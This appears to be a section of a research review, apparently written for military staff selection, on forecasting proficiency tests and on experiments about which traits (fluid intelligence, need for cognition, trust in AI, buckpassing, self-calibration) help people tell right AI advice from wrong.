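*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports in its abstract that the test explains 75 percent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. An earlier account of the test gave more than 60 percent for the whole test and about 40 percent for the reasoning tasks alone. A share of variance is the square of a correlation, so these figures correspond to correlations of about 0.87, 0.77 and 0.63. The last is close to the correlation that Merkle and colleagues found.

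It is unclear from the abstract whether the 75 percent refers to people's accuracy scores or to their underlying skill after a correction for measurement error. The two can differ widely, because scores also depend on luck, which no test can predict. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, randomly split the questions that forecasters in the first tournament had answered into two halves. Accuracy on one half correlated at 0.74 with accuracy on the other, so even a perfect measure of skill could explain only about 74 percent of the variation in such scores.

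Only a perfect test could explain 75 percent of the variance in scores like these. Either the accuracy scores in the newer study were more reliable, or the figure was corrected for measurement error. If it was corrected and the reliability was similar, the test would explain about 56 percent of the variance in actual scores, a correlation of 0.75. That would still be far better than any trait scale, but the estimate uses a reliability measured in different forecasters.

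The test's forecasting questions have been partly checked. Setti and colleagues, who include several of the test's developers, describe a preregistered plan to use forecasts from three survey waves to predict accuracy in two others. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024) describes a seven-survey design in which the same people answered different questions in those waves, with only about a month between the first and last waves. The check by Merkle and colleagues used new people but covered only the reasoning tasks. Neither check shows how well the full test would predict the accuracy of people outside the study, or of the same people two years later.

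### Five families of skill measures

Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 ways of spotting good forecasters and sorted them into five families. They then compared some of these measures using data from 515 people who had worked alone in the first tournament. The table gives each measure's correlation with accuracy, so a positive number means that people who scored higher on the measure tended to forecast better. For measures based on people's forecasts, the researchers used half of the questions to calculate the measure and the other half to calculate accuracy.

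| Family | Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Brier scores relative to other forecasters | 0.74 |
| Comparison with peers | Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 |
| Behaviour | Updating in small steps | 0.45 |
| Behaviour | Updating often | 0.32 |
| Disposition | Four reasoning tests combined | 0.27 |
| Disposition | Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Expertise | Political knowledge | 0.10 |
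| Expertise | Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

An advanced degree made no difference either. People who rated themselves as more conscientious made slightly worse forecasts (a correlation of −0.13), although conscientiousness predicts performance in most jobs. A selection board that picked forecasters by credentials, confidence and diligence would do little better than chance.

Atanasov and Himmelstein also put the measures into a model that keeps a predictor only if it improves the prediction enough to justify the added complexity. When past accuracy was excluded, closeness to the crowd had the largest weight, the reasoning tests had a very small one, and the model dropped AOT and political knowledge. When past accuracy was included, the model dropped the reasoning tests too.

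Reasoning tests correlated at only 0.27 with accuracy among the tournament's volunteers, compared with 0.67 in the larger online sample studied by Merkle and colleagues. The gap matters for armed forces because their officers are probably more like the volunteers. Range restriction could explain some of the gap, but to explain all of it, the volunteers' scores would have to be less than a third as spread out as the online sample's. The tournament's tests were also shorter and less reliable, but correcting for that raises the correlation only to about 0.34.

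Differences between the forecasting tasks probably explain the rest of the gap. Tournament forecasters could research a question for weeks and revise their answers, so effort mattered a lot. The newer studies collected numerical forecasts in surveys, and the format confused some people. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports that some respondents entered their five numbers in reverse order or in the shape of a bell curve. The reasoning tests may partly have predicted who understood the instructions, and staff officers probably differ less in that. If officers' scores were half as spread out as those of the online sample, the correlation of 0.67 would fall to about 0.41.

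### Track records and the number of questions needed

Past accuracy best predicts future accuracy because it reflects reasoning, knowledge and effort in whatever mix the questions require, whereas a test of one ability captures only part of that. But Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) point out in *The Wisdom of Many in Few* that a track record takes time to build, because nobody can score the forecasts until the events have happened.

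The number of questions needed depends on how much luck each one involves. In the first tournament, the correlation of 0.74 came from about 21 questions in each half. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a lower correlation, 0.54, for the paid workers in the second tournament, who had about 27 questions in each half. Applied to these correlations, the standard Spearman-Brown formula gives the expected reliability of a longer or shorter record.

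| Resolved questions | Reliability, going by the first tournament | Reliability, going by the second tournament's paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Ten questions are too few to judge anyone's accuracy. Fifty may be enough to find people who are clearly better or worse than average, but 100 is safer for selecting individuals. Atanasov and Himmelstein likewise recommend asking 100 or more questions over six to nine months if an organisation has the resources. A planning cell that scored one forecast per officer each week would need about two years to reach 100, and many of the officers would have moved to another post by then.

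Track records also become less predictive over time. Forecasters' rankings in one season of the first tournament correlated at only 0.37 to 0.44 with their rankings in the next. An officer's record from a previous posting would therefore predict accuracy less well than the table suggests, particularly if the new job involved a different region or kind of operation.

### Scoring against peers

Armed forces could get an earlier answer by comparing each person's forecasts with those of a group. The average forecast of a crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members, because their individual errors partly cancel out. A proxy score treats that average as a temporary stand-in for the truth:

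proxy score = 2 × (forecast − crowd forecast)²

Suppose the crowd gives a bridge a 70 percent chance of falling. An officer who says 60 percent scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, and one who says 20 percent scores 2 × 0.5² = 0.50. Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score, but these can be calculated before anyone knows whether the bridge falls.

In the first tournament, proxy scores based only on people's initial forecasts still correlated at 0.52 with their accuracy on other questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe a study by Witkowski and colleagues that compared pairs of forecasters. The forecaster with the better proxy score on 30 questions was more accurate on other questions about 65 percent of the time.

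Peer scoring penalises people who are right when the group is wrong. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest combining it with other measures when looking for outstanding forecasters. This problem could be worse in a headquarters, where everyone may be using the same AI system. If most officers adopt the system's estimate, it becomes the crowd's forecast, and the officer who spots its mistake gets the worst score. A service using these scores would need to collect each officer's forecast before anyone had seen the system's.

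### Forecasting skill and the use of advice

None of the tests in the battery used by Merkle and colleagues measures how people treat advice from a person or an AI system. People solve the problems alone, and the tests were validated against the test-takers' own forecasts. If forecasting skill is again the only link between test scores and good use of advice, and correlates at 0.3 with the second, even a test that correlates at 0.67 with forecasting accuracy would correlate at only 0.20 with good use of advice.

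The Bayesian tasks come closest to testing the skill a staff officer needs. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the enemy will use the northern of two roads, but a system that is right 80 percent of the time on such questions picks the southern one. The officer's estimate for the northern road should fall to about 27 percent, so the officer should follow the system. Someone who does well on the Bayesian tasks ought to be able to work this out when given the system's accuracy, but an officer usually has to estimate it, along with the accuracy of their own judgement.

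Choosing tests by how well they predict forecasting accuracy could remove the ones most relevant to reliance. Two of the least informative scores in the battery came from a general knowledge quiz that included some questions with no correct answer. One score measured how people handled those impossible questions, and the other measured how well their confidence matched their accuracy on the rest. Both concern knowing the limits of one's own knowledge, which calibrated reliance depends on. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge that tests that looked uninformative may capture abilities their single proficiency score misses.

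A closer work sample for a staff post would be a set of machine-drafted plans, some with planted errors, which candidates accept, amend or reject under time pressure. The set would need to include sound plans, because otherwise a candidate could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

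## Experiments on which traits help people reject wrong AI advice

Shaw and Nave (2026) ran a simple version of that test in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles instead of plans. They gave people a chatbot that was sometimes wrong and checked whether people with particular traits caught more of its errors.

People can avoid an AI system's errors in several ways. Some rarely ask for its advice, some ask but seldom follow it, and some follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Only the last group distinguishes good advice from bad. An officer who never opens the software avoids its errors but also loses its help, so a trait that merely makes people use AI less, or follow it less, may not be worth selecting for.

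### Seven puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In Study 1, 359 people worked through seven puzzles from an extended Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) in a university laboratory. A random third of them (121) worked alone. The other 238 could consult an on-screen chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation either way.

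Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. The difference of about 13 percentage points measures how well the group told right advice from wrong. It would be zero if they could not tell at all and 100 if they always could.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
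| No chatbot | 45.8 percent |
| Chatbot set to be right | 71.0 percent |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 31.5 percent |

The last two figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If they did as well on those puzzles as people without a chatbot, then people who consulted it answered about 92 percent correctly when it was right and about 19 percent correctly when it was wrong.

The 79.8 percent figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves, so some of those who "followed" it would have given the same answer anyway. People also had some reason to follow it, since it was right half the time, while people working alone solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chatbot scored 51 percent, about five points more than people without it. Their mistake was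 not checking the chatbot's answers, because a little arithmetic would have shown which ones were wrong.

### Fluid intelligence, trust and need for cognition

After the puzzles, participants took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence and filled in short questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition. Shaw and Nave report the effect of each trait as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so following 79.8 percent of wrong answers means odds of about 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.23 multiplies those odds by 0.23 for each standard deviation a person scores above average.

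| Trait | Odds ratio for following wrong advice | 95 percent confidence interval | Approximate share of wrong advice followed by someone one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.23 | 0.12 to 0.44 | 48 percent |
| Need for cognition | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.36 to 1.51 | 75 percent |
| Trust in AI | 3.47 | 1.79 to 6.73 | 93 percent |

The last column applies each ratio to the overall rate of 79.8 percent. It probably exaggerates the differences somewhat, because the statistical model estimates the odds for a given person on a given puzzle, and the average rate across many people and puzzles changes less.

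Fluid intelligence had its effect mainly after people had seen the chatbot's answer. People with higher scores used the chatbot slightly less, but this could be chance (odds ratio 0.70, p = 0.06). People with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, used the chatbot less (odds ratio 0.65) and were more accurate on puzzles where it was set to be wrong (odds ratio 1.86). Once they had asked for its answer, however, they followed wrong advice about as often as everyone else, so much of their advantage probably came from not asking. The confidence interval for following wrong advice is wide, so need for cognition could still have a useful effect there.

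This difference matters in a headquarters because officers will not always be able to choose whether to consult the AI. If Agent Network sends a commander's staff a set of options, everyone on the staff sees them, so a trait that protects people by keeping them away from the chatbot would not help.

Participants who reported more trust in AI also used it more (1.64) and followed more of its wrong advice. But they rated their trust after working with the chatbot, so the ratings may partly reflect how much they had just relied on it. A service that wanted to screen staff for trust would have to measure it before they worked with the AI.

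### Skill at the task as an explanation

The puzzles and the fluid intelligence test both require people to solve unfamiliar problems. Anyone who can solve the bat-and-ball problem can see that ten cents is wrong, whatever their attitude to advice. The odds ratio of 0.23 may therefore mostly show that people who are good at puzzles can spot errors in them.

To separate skill at the task from skill at handling advice, researchers would have to measure how well each person does alone and then compare how people who do equally well handle advice. Study 1 does not allow this, because each participant either had a chatbot throughout or never had one. In the two later studies, each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, which is not enough to measure anyone's skill.

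Lack of skill probably doesn't fully explain why people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers. People working alone solved 46 percent of the puzzles, but people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer rejected it only 20 percent of the time. Unless those who consulted it were much weaker solvers, many of them accepted an error they could have found.

Knowing the answer also helped people resist a chatbot that argued for a different one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI system for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the system which answer to defend. Among people whose first answer was correct, the estimated chance that the system would talk them out of it was 82 percent for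 those who had been 50 percent confident and 60 percent for those who had been 90 percent confident. Among people whose first answer was wrong, confidence made much less difference (83 and 77 percent).

If task skill explains the effect, fluid intelligence should help officers most with errors they can find by reasoning, such as a timetable that does not add up. But an officer has to know how an infrared-guided weapon works to notice that cloud cover will blind it. A test of professional knowledge might be better than Raven's matrices at predicting who catches that kind of error, but neither experiment tested this.

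The effect would also look smaller among officers if their scores varied less than those of Shaw and Nave's participants. If officers' scores were half as spread out, the odds ratio per standard deviation would be about 0.48 instead of 0.23. The effect would still be sizeable, but this estimate is based on one laboratory study.

### Results with a deadline, and over all three studies

Study 2 had 485 participants and gave about half of them 30 seconds for each puzzle. Trust in AI again predicted following the chatbot, but fluid intelligence and need for cognition did not. This may not contradict the Study 1 result for fluid intelligence, because the analysis appears to count right and wrong advice together. A trait that helped people follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice could leave the total unchanged.

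The effect of the deadline is relevant to staff work. Without a deadline, participants followed 80.3 percent of the AI's right answers and 74.6 percent of its wrong ones, a gap of about six points. With a deadline, they followed 67.4 percent of right answers and 72.3 percent of wrong ones, so they showed no sign of telling them apart. The change in the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, which may have lowered the follow rates under the deadline. They found no evidence that any of the three traits mattered more or less under time pressure.

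Shaw and Nave then pooled all three studies with a small online sample, for a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts. The third study had added payment and feedback. Overall, the odds of a correct answer were 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. This ratio fell to about 11 for someone one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence and to about 13 for someone equally high in need for cognition. It rose to about 45 for someone high in trust.

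Accuracy therefore depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right, even among people with high ability or a strong liking for hard thinking. A smaller figure also does not prove better judgement, because people who never consulted the chatbot would be equally accurate whether it was right or wrong.

A second pooled analysis covers only the cases in which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They followed its answer in 73.2 percent of these cases, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7 percent, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer in 7.1 percent. People with higher fluid intelligence or need for cognition had lower odds of following the wrong answer instead of correcting it (odds ratios of 0.37 and 0.46), while people with more trust in AI had higher odds (4.36).

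With more data, need for cognition was associated with better handling of wrong advice, including among people who had asked for the advice. But this comparison counts only rejections that ended in a correct solution, so it reflects puzzle-solving ability as well as doubt about the chatbot. It also doesn't measure whether people accepted correct advice, which is the other half of calibrated reliance.

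### Why less reliance is not better reliance

Most trait findings in this research concern wrong advice, which makes rejection look like a virtue. Whether it is one depends on how often the AI is right. Call that share *p*. Someone who always follows the AI is correct with probability *p*. The participants in Study 1 who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7 percent of right answers and rejected 20.2 percent of wrong ones. If every rejection of a wrong answer produces the right one, their accuracy is:

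accuracy = 0.927 × *p* + 0.202 × (1 − *p*)

Always following is better when *p* is larger than this. Rearranging gives:

0.073 × *p* > 0.202 × (1 − *p*)

*p* > 0.202 ÷ (0.202 + 0.073) = 0.73

Once the AI is right more than about 73 percent of the time, people who behave like these participants would do better to accept all its advice. They catch some errors, but they also reject 7 percent of the right answers, and right answers become more common as the AI improves.

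The assumption about rejections overstates the participants' accuracy, because in the pooled data about a quarter of the people who rejected a wrong answer gave another wrong one. Applying that share to Study 1 lowers the threshold to about 67 percent. The participants in Study 2 who had no deadline were worse at telling right advice from wrong, and their threshold is 56 percent even without this adjustment.

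The table also includes a hypothetical sceptic who follows 60 percent of right advice and 47 percent of wrong advice. Both rates are lower than those of the Study 1 participants, but the 13-point gap is the same, so the sceptic is exactly as good as they were at telling right advice from wrong.

| How often the AI is right | Accuracy if always following | Accuracy of Study 1 participants | Accuracy of the sceptic |
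|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 56 percent | 56 percent |
| 73 percent | 73 percent | 73 percent | 58 percent |
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 85 percent | 59 percent |
| 97 percent | 97 percent | 91 percent | 60 percent |

The sceptic rejects 53 percent of wrong answers, compared with the participants' 20 percent, so the sceptic would score higher in an experiment that counted only the errors people caught, or on a selection test made up only of planted errors. But with an AI that is right nine times in ten, the sceptic is wrong nearly three times as often as the participants.

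The calculation treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which they seldom are in military planning. Suppose carrying out an unsound plan does ten times as much harm as discarding a sound one. Checking as the participants did would then be better than accepting everything, unless the AI was right more than about 96.5 percent of the time. The best tool in the DASH-3 trial produced viable plans 97 percent of the time, so the choice would be close even there. For a less accurate tool, imperfect checking would be clearly worthwhile.

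People who consider themselves experts can rely too little on AI advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI system. When the system advised on every decision, participants who rated their own expertise highly accepted less of its advice as the session went on. The advice was always appropriate, so this growing resistance could only hurt them. The researchers attribute it to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the advice with one's own judgement. Experienced planners who review machine-drafted plans all day could tire in the same way.

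### Need for cognition in other experiments

Jones and colleagues also found that people high in need for cognition resisted AI advice more. In their first three experiments, participants completed a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion that included need for cognition as one of its ten scales. The AI persuaded people 3.9 percentage points less often for each standard deviation they scored above average on that scale. The p-value of 0.005 is right at the threshold under a strict correction for testing ten scales. The result also averages over true and false claims, so it does not show whether these people were harder to mislead or just harder to persuade in general.

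Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found that people's attitude to AI predicted whether they used it, but their need for cognition (how much they enjoy thinking) did not (p = 0.50). The researchers gave participants short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist or adding 27 and 56, and let them choose whether to use a chatbot. Participants used it on 47 percent of the tasks, although it did not save them a significant amount of time. Few people would find such simple tasks intellectually rewarding, so the result may not apply to harder work, which people who enjoy thinking have more reason to do themselves.

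The table sets these findings beside those of Shaw and Nave.

| Experiment | Using AI | Following it | Telling right advice from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Less use | No clear effect for wrong advice | More accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps through using it less |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | No clear effect | No clear effect | No separate result |
| Shaw and Nave, all studies | No separate result | Less following of wrong advice | Accuracy depended slightly less on the AI |
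| Jones and colleagues | Everyone had to talk to the AI | Less persuaded | True and false claims combined |
| Yu and colleagues | No effect found | Not measured | Not measured |

When researchers find an effect of need for cognition, people who score higher on it rely less on AI. None of these results shows that people who enjoy thinking accept right advice as readily as others while rejecting more of the wrong advice. A service using the questionnaire could be selecting only for independence from AI, which would be harmful if the tool is accurate.

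Beliefs about AI may also have different effects on asking for advice and on following it. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose whether to ask an AI system for advice. Those who thought more highly of AI's capabilities asked more often, but neither these beliefs nor age, gender, education or type of employment predicted how much people relied on the advice once they had it. People who used AI more often in daily life relied on it more, but the correlation was only 0.16. These reliance results do not distinguish right advice from wrong. Unlike that paper, Shaw and Nave found that trust predicted both whether people used AI and whether they followed its advice, possibly because they asked about trust after the task.

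### Habits of deciding and deferring

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, measured three decision-making habits: vigilance (searching carefully before deciding), hypervigilance (deciding in a rushed and anxious way) and buckpassing (leaving decisions to others). One buckpassing item reads "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me."

The 810 participants were volunteers from 69 countries. Each judged whether ten statements about nutrition, such as "Pregnant women should be eating for two" (a myth), were facts or myths. They could ask to see ChatGPT's answer and then an explanation. The answer was right for six statements and wrong for four. The instructions included a warning that ChatGPT might not always be accurate.

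People high in buckpassing looked at the AI's answer for 33 percent of the statements, compared with 25 percent for people low in it. After Mei and colleagues allowed for age, education, nutrition knowledge and opinion of AI, the link was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). People high in buckpassing were also more likely to say they had relied on the AI most or all of the time (20 percent, compared with 12 percent of people low in it).

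Vigilance had no clear effect on whether people looked at the AI's answer or on how much they said they relied on it. But among those who opened an explanation, more vigilant people spent longer on it before deciding, and people high in buckpassing spent less. The differences were small. One standard deviation on either scale corresponded to about 1.2 seconds, and people took 14 seconds on average.

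None of this produced a clear difference in accuracy. People high in buckpassing judged 68 percent of the statements correctly, and people low in it judged 71 percent correctly. The high group also did somewhat worse after seeing a wrong AI answer, but that difference was not statistically significant. Mei and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people who pass the buck overrely on AI or merely consult it more.

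For the group as a whole, the results on wrong advice closely resemble those from the puzzles.

| | Correct after looking at the AI's answer | Correct without looking |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90 percent | 84 percent |
| AI wrong | 23 percent | 57 percent |

With only two possible answers, getting 23 percent right after seeing wrong advice means following it 77 percent of the time. People who looked at the advice followed 90 percent of right answers and 77 percent of wrong ones, the same 13-point gap as in Shaw and Nave's first study. They would do better to follow every answer they asked for if the AI were right more than about 70 percent of the time (0.23 ÷ 0.33). This calculation requires no generous assumption, because rejecting a wrong answer to a two-choice question always gives the right one. The thresholds for the two tasks are similar, even though the tasks are quite different.

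People chose when to look at the AI's advice and probably did so when they were unsure, so the AI did not cause the whole difference between looking and not looking. The AI was right only 60 percent of the time, while people who judged without it were right almost three-quarters of the time, so a habit of consulting it was a handicap there. The same habit could be an advantage with a tool that was right 97 percent of the time, so these results can't show whether a service should avoid officers who readily defer.

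The buckpassing questionnaire is also as easy to fake as the other self-report scales.

### Cognitive reflection and numeracy

Shaw and Nave could not use the CRT as a separate predictor because its puzzles were the task in their experiments. Other research on cognitive reflection and numeracy has mostly measured how much people favour advice from an algorithm. In four studies by Yang, people with high CRT scores preferred algorithmic advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that more numerate people gave an algorithm's advice more weight.

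These findings need not conflict with the idea that reflective people resist AI, because they concern a different behaviour. Someone can think that a good statistical model usually beats human judgement and still notice when it has made an obvious mistake. Like scepticism, a preference for algorithms is useful or not depending on how accurate the algorithms are. Preferring algorithmic advice shows that a person is willing to use or follow it, not that they can tell when it is wrong.

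The 2019 research also predates today's chatbots. Its participants received advice as a bare number, which they could average with their own estimate. A staff officer receives a fluent plan with reasons attached, and can't average its route across a river with the one they would have chosen. The numeracy result is therefore weak evidence about who will catch errors in a machine-drafted plan.

Numeracy could still matter where an AI system reports its reliability, because using that figure well takes the same kind of calculation as the Bayesian tasks in the Forecasting Proficiency Test. None of the experiments described here tested whether people who are good at such calculations use an AI system's stated accuracy well.

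### Actively open-minded thinking

One web search and one preprint search found no direct test of whether actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicts reliance on AI, but two searches are too few to rule out that one exists. For now, the case for using AOT to screen people for posts that involve AI advice has to rest on evidence about forecasting and related traits.

In Study 1, Shaw and Nave measured need for closure, the wish to reach a conclusion quickly. People high in it used the chatbot no more than others did, but were more likely to follow its advice once they had asked for it (odds ratio 2.11, p = 0.036). They were not significantly less accurate. The result loosely fits the idea that open-minded people examine advice for longer. However, it covers all the chatbot's advice, not just the wrong advice, and need for closure did not predict accuracy in the first forecasting tournament,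 while AOT did.

In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), people who scored higher on openness to experience also relied less on AI advice. The evidence was modest (p = 0.035), and openness was one of five personality traits analysed. Despite the similar name, openness differs from AOT. It is a broad trait that includes curiosity and a liking for new ideas, and a person can have both and still never look for evidence against their own views. Reliance in that experiment meant changing one's decision after seeing the advice, so lower reliance could mean better judgement or more stubbornness.

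It is unclear whether AOT should increase or reduce reliance on AI advice. An officer high in AOT who has already sketched a good plan might give it up when the AI proposes a different one. The same officer might also look for reasons to doubt the AI's proposal, much as people high in AOT gathered more information in Haran's experiments. These tendencies would have opposite effects on reliance, so a study that measured only how often people followed advice could miss both.

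Researchers could run a simple, direct test by adding the seven-item AOT scale to an experiment like Shaw and Nave's and comparing how often people high and low in AOT followed right advice and wrong advice. If AOT correlates with telling right advice from wrong as weakly as it did with forecasting accuracy in the first tournament (0.10), the test would need almost 800 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the link.

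## Experiments on self-knowledge and the benefit from AI assistance

To choose between her own answer and an AI system's, an officer needs to know how often her own answers are right. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024, later published in *Management Science*), Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested whether people with this self-knowledge gain more from AI.

### Judging ages from photographs

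The 732 participants were US residents hired through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Each looked at 160 photographs of faces and used a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21. Half of the people pictured were over 21. Of the participants, 493 chosen at random also saw an AI system's estimate for 80 of the photographs, and the other 239 saw none. Those 493 read in the instructions that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. Nobody learned during the task which answers were right.

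Participants judged 80 photographs without AI, and their answers were used to measure each person's ability and self-calibration. Ability was the share of photographs judged correctly, counting any answer above 50 percent as "over 21". Self-calibration compared that share with the person's confidence. For example, someone who gives a 20 percent chance that a face is over 21 is 80 percent confident that it is under 21.

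self-calibration = −|average confidence − share correct|

A person who is right on 65 percent of photographs scores −10 if their average confidence is either 75 or 55 percent. A perfect score is zero. About four in five participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 points.

The measure averages over all the photographs, so it misses part of what calibrated reliance requires. Someone who reports 65 percent confidence every time and is right 65 percent of the time scores perfectly without knowing which answers are wrong. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, therefore looked at individual decisions. People predicted strangers' incomes, rated their confidence and then saw an AI system's suggestion. Their error rates were significantly higher when they had been sure of a wrong answer or unsure of a right one.

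### How overrating oneself wastes good advice

Suppose two officers judge whether the vehicle in each drone image is real or a decoy. Each officer is right on 65 of 100 images. An AI system is right on 80, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

| Who is right | Images out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both the officer and the AI | 52 |
| Only the AI | 28 |
| Only the officer | 13 |
| Neither | 7 |

The first officer knows that she is right about 65 percent of the time, so she takes the AI's answer whenever it disagrees with hers, and she gets 80 images right. The second officer believes she is right 85 percent of the time. She therefore thinks she is more accurate than the AI, keeps her own answer in all 41 disagreements, and gets 65 right. She may have nothing against AI. Both officers choose the answer they think is more likely to be correct, but the second overestimates her own accuracy.

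If she had estimated her accuracy at 75 percent, she would still have taken the AI's answers and lost nothing. Overconfidence does harm only when it changes which answer a person chooses. In real work, confidence varies from image to image, so even moderate overconfidence will lead people to reject some AI answers they should accept. Underconfidence does harm when the AI is poor. If the AI was right on only 55 images, an officer who was right on 65 but thought she was guessing would defer to it and get ten fewer images right.

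### Ability, self-calibration and the gain from AI

Without AI, participants judged 65.5 percent of the photographs correctly, and AI assistance raised this by 6.9 points. People one standard deviation above average in ability gained 2.2 points less than average. Among people of equal ability, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained 1.4 points more. The table applies Caplin and colleagues' coefficients to four hypothetical people, each one standard deviation above or below average in ability and in calibration.

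| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, well calibrated | 62.2 percent | 71.9 percent | 9.7 |
| Low ability, poorly calibrated | 61.8 percent | 68.8 percent | 7.0 |
| High ability, well calibrated | 70.1 percent | 75.5 percent | 5.4 |
| High ability, poorly calibrated | 69.8 percent | 72.4 percent | 2.6 |

People of low ability who knew their limits gained the most from AI, but a commander cares more about how accurate an officer is with AI than about how much she improved. Accuracy with AI was 1.8 points higher for each standard deviation of ability and 1.5 points higher for each standard deviation of self-calibration. Self-calibration made almost no difference to accuracy without AI. With AI, a person of low ability and good self-calibration did about as well as a person of high ability and poor self-calibration.

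A short version of Raven's matrices added only about 0.2 points to accuracy with AI once the statistical model included the other two measures. Fluid intelligence had mattered much more with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where reasoning could expose the AI's errors. For a perceptual task like this one, a service's existing tests of general ability probably would not also measure self-calibration.

None of the four hypothetical people does as well as the AI, which was right on about 76 percent of the photographs. Among real participants with AI, 68 percent did worse than they would have by accepting every recommendation. Doing so would have raised the group's average by about four points, more than twice the benefit of being one standard deviation better calibrated. Telling staff to accept every recommendation is only safe, however, when somebody has established that the tool is more accurate than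 its users.

In the online appendix to the published paper, Caplin and colleagues separated the photographs the AI judged correctly from those it got wrong. When the AI was right, people one standard deviation more confident relative to their accuracy gained 2.5 points less from it. When it was wrong, they lost 1.9 points less, although that difference could be due to chance. Overconfidence therefore led mainly to underreliance, though it may also have protected people somewhat against overreliance. The AI was right 76% of the time, so overall the more overconfident people gained about 1.5 points less from it (0.76 × 2.5 − 0.24 × 1.9). The difference would be smaller with a tool that was wrong more often.

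Measurement error does not appear to explain this result. Eighty photographs measure ability imperfectly, so self-calibration might have predicted the gain only because it captured some of the ability they missed. In that case, it should also have predicted accuracy among people who never had AI, but it did not. Correcting for measurement error also increased the estimated effect of self-calibration on the gain, from 1.35 to 1.84 points.

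### The simulation without miscalibration

Caplin and colleagues also asked how the differences between people would change if everyone were perfectly calibrated. They measured inequality as the gap in predicted accuracy between the people at the 75th and 25th percentiles of the group.

| | Gap without AI | Gap with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants as they were | 5.84 points | 3.86 points |
| Everyone perfectly calibrated (simulated) | 5.80 points | 2.30 points |

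AI assistance narrowed the gap by 34 percent. In the simulation it narrowed the gap by 61 percent, which is the basis for the claim that removing miscalibration would nearly double AI's effect on inequality. The effect would grow because the less able participants also tended to be worse calibrated, so they had more to gain from both AI assistance and better calibration.

No participants received calibration training. The researchers took the model they had fitted to participants' real scores and recalculated its predictions with everyone's self-calibration error set to zero. This assumes that self-calibration causes the larger gain, rather than merely accompanying another cause such as care over the task. It also assumes that newly calibrated people would use AI as naturally calibrated people do, and that the relationship in the data stays linear up to perfect calibration, which few people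 approach.

The gap of 2.30 points is also close to what the ability coefficients alone produce. A standard deviation of ability corresponds to 3.96 points without AI and 1.80 with it, a fall of 55 percent. The simulation therefore restates the regression and adds no independent evidence that training would work. Ma and colleagues came closer to testing whether training works in a later experiment that actually adjusted people's self-confidence. Underreliance fell and performance improved, but overreliance did not fall.

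### A replication with radiologists

Judging ages requires no training and has no professional stakes. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026), who co-wrote the original paper, looked for the same pattern among professional radiologists. He used public data from an earlier experiment in which they gave probabilities for findings on chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. He did not preregister the new analysis.

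His first version covered the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases with and without AI. He measured ability and self-calibration on half of the patients and the effect of AI on the other half. On average, AI raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Radiologists one standard deviation better calibrated gained 1.9 points more (p = 0.04). Those one standard deviation more accurate gained 1.5 points less, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.12). For accurate but poorly calibrated radiologists, the model predicted that AI would lower accuracy by 1.5 points.

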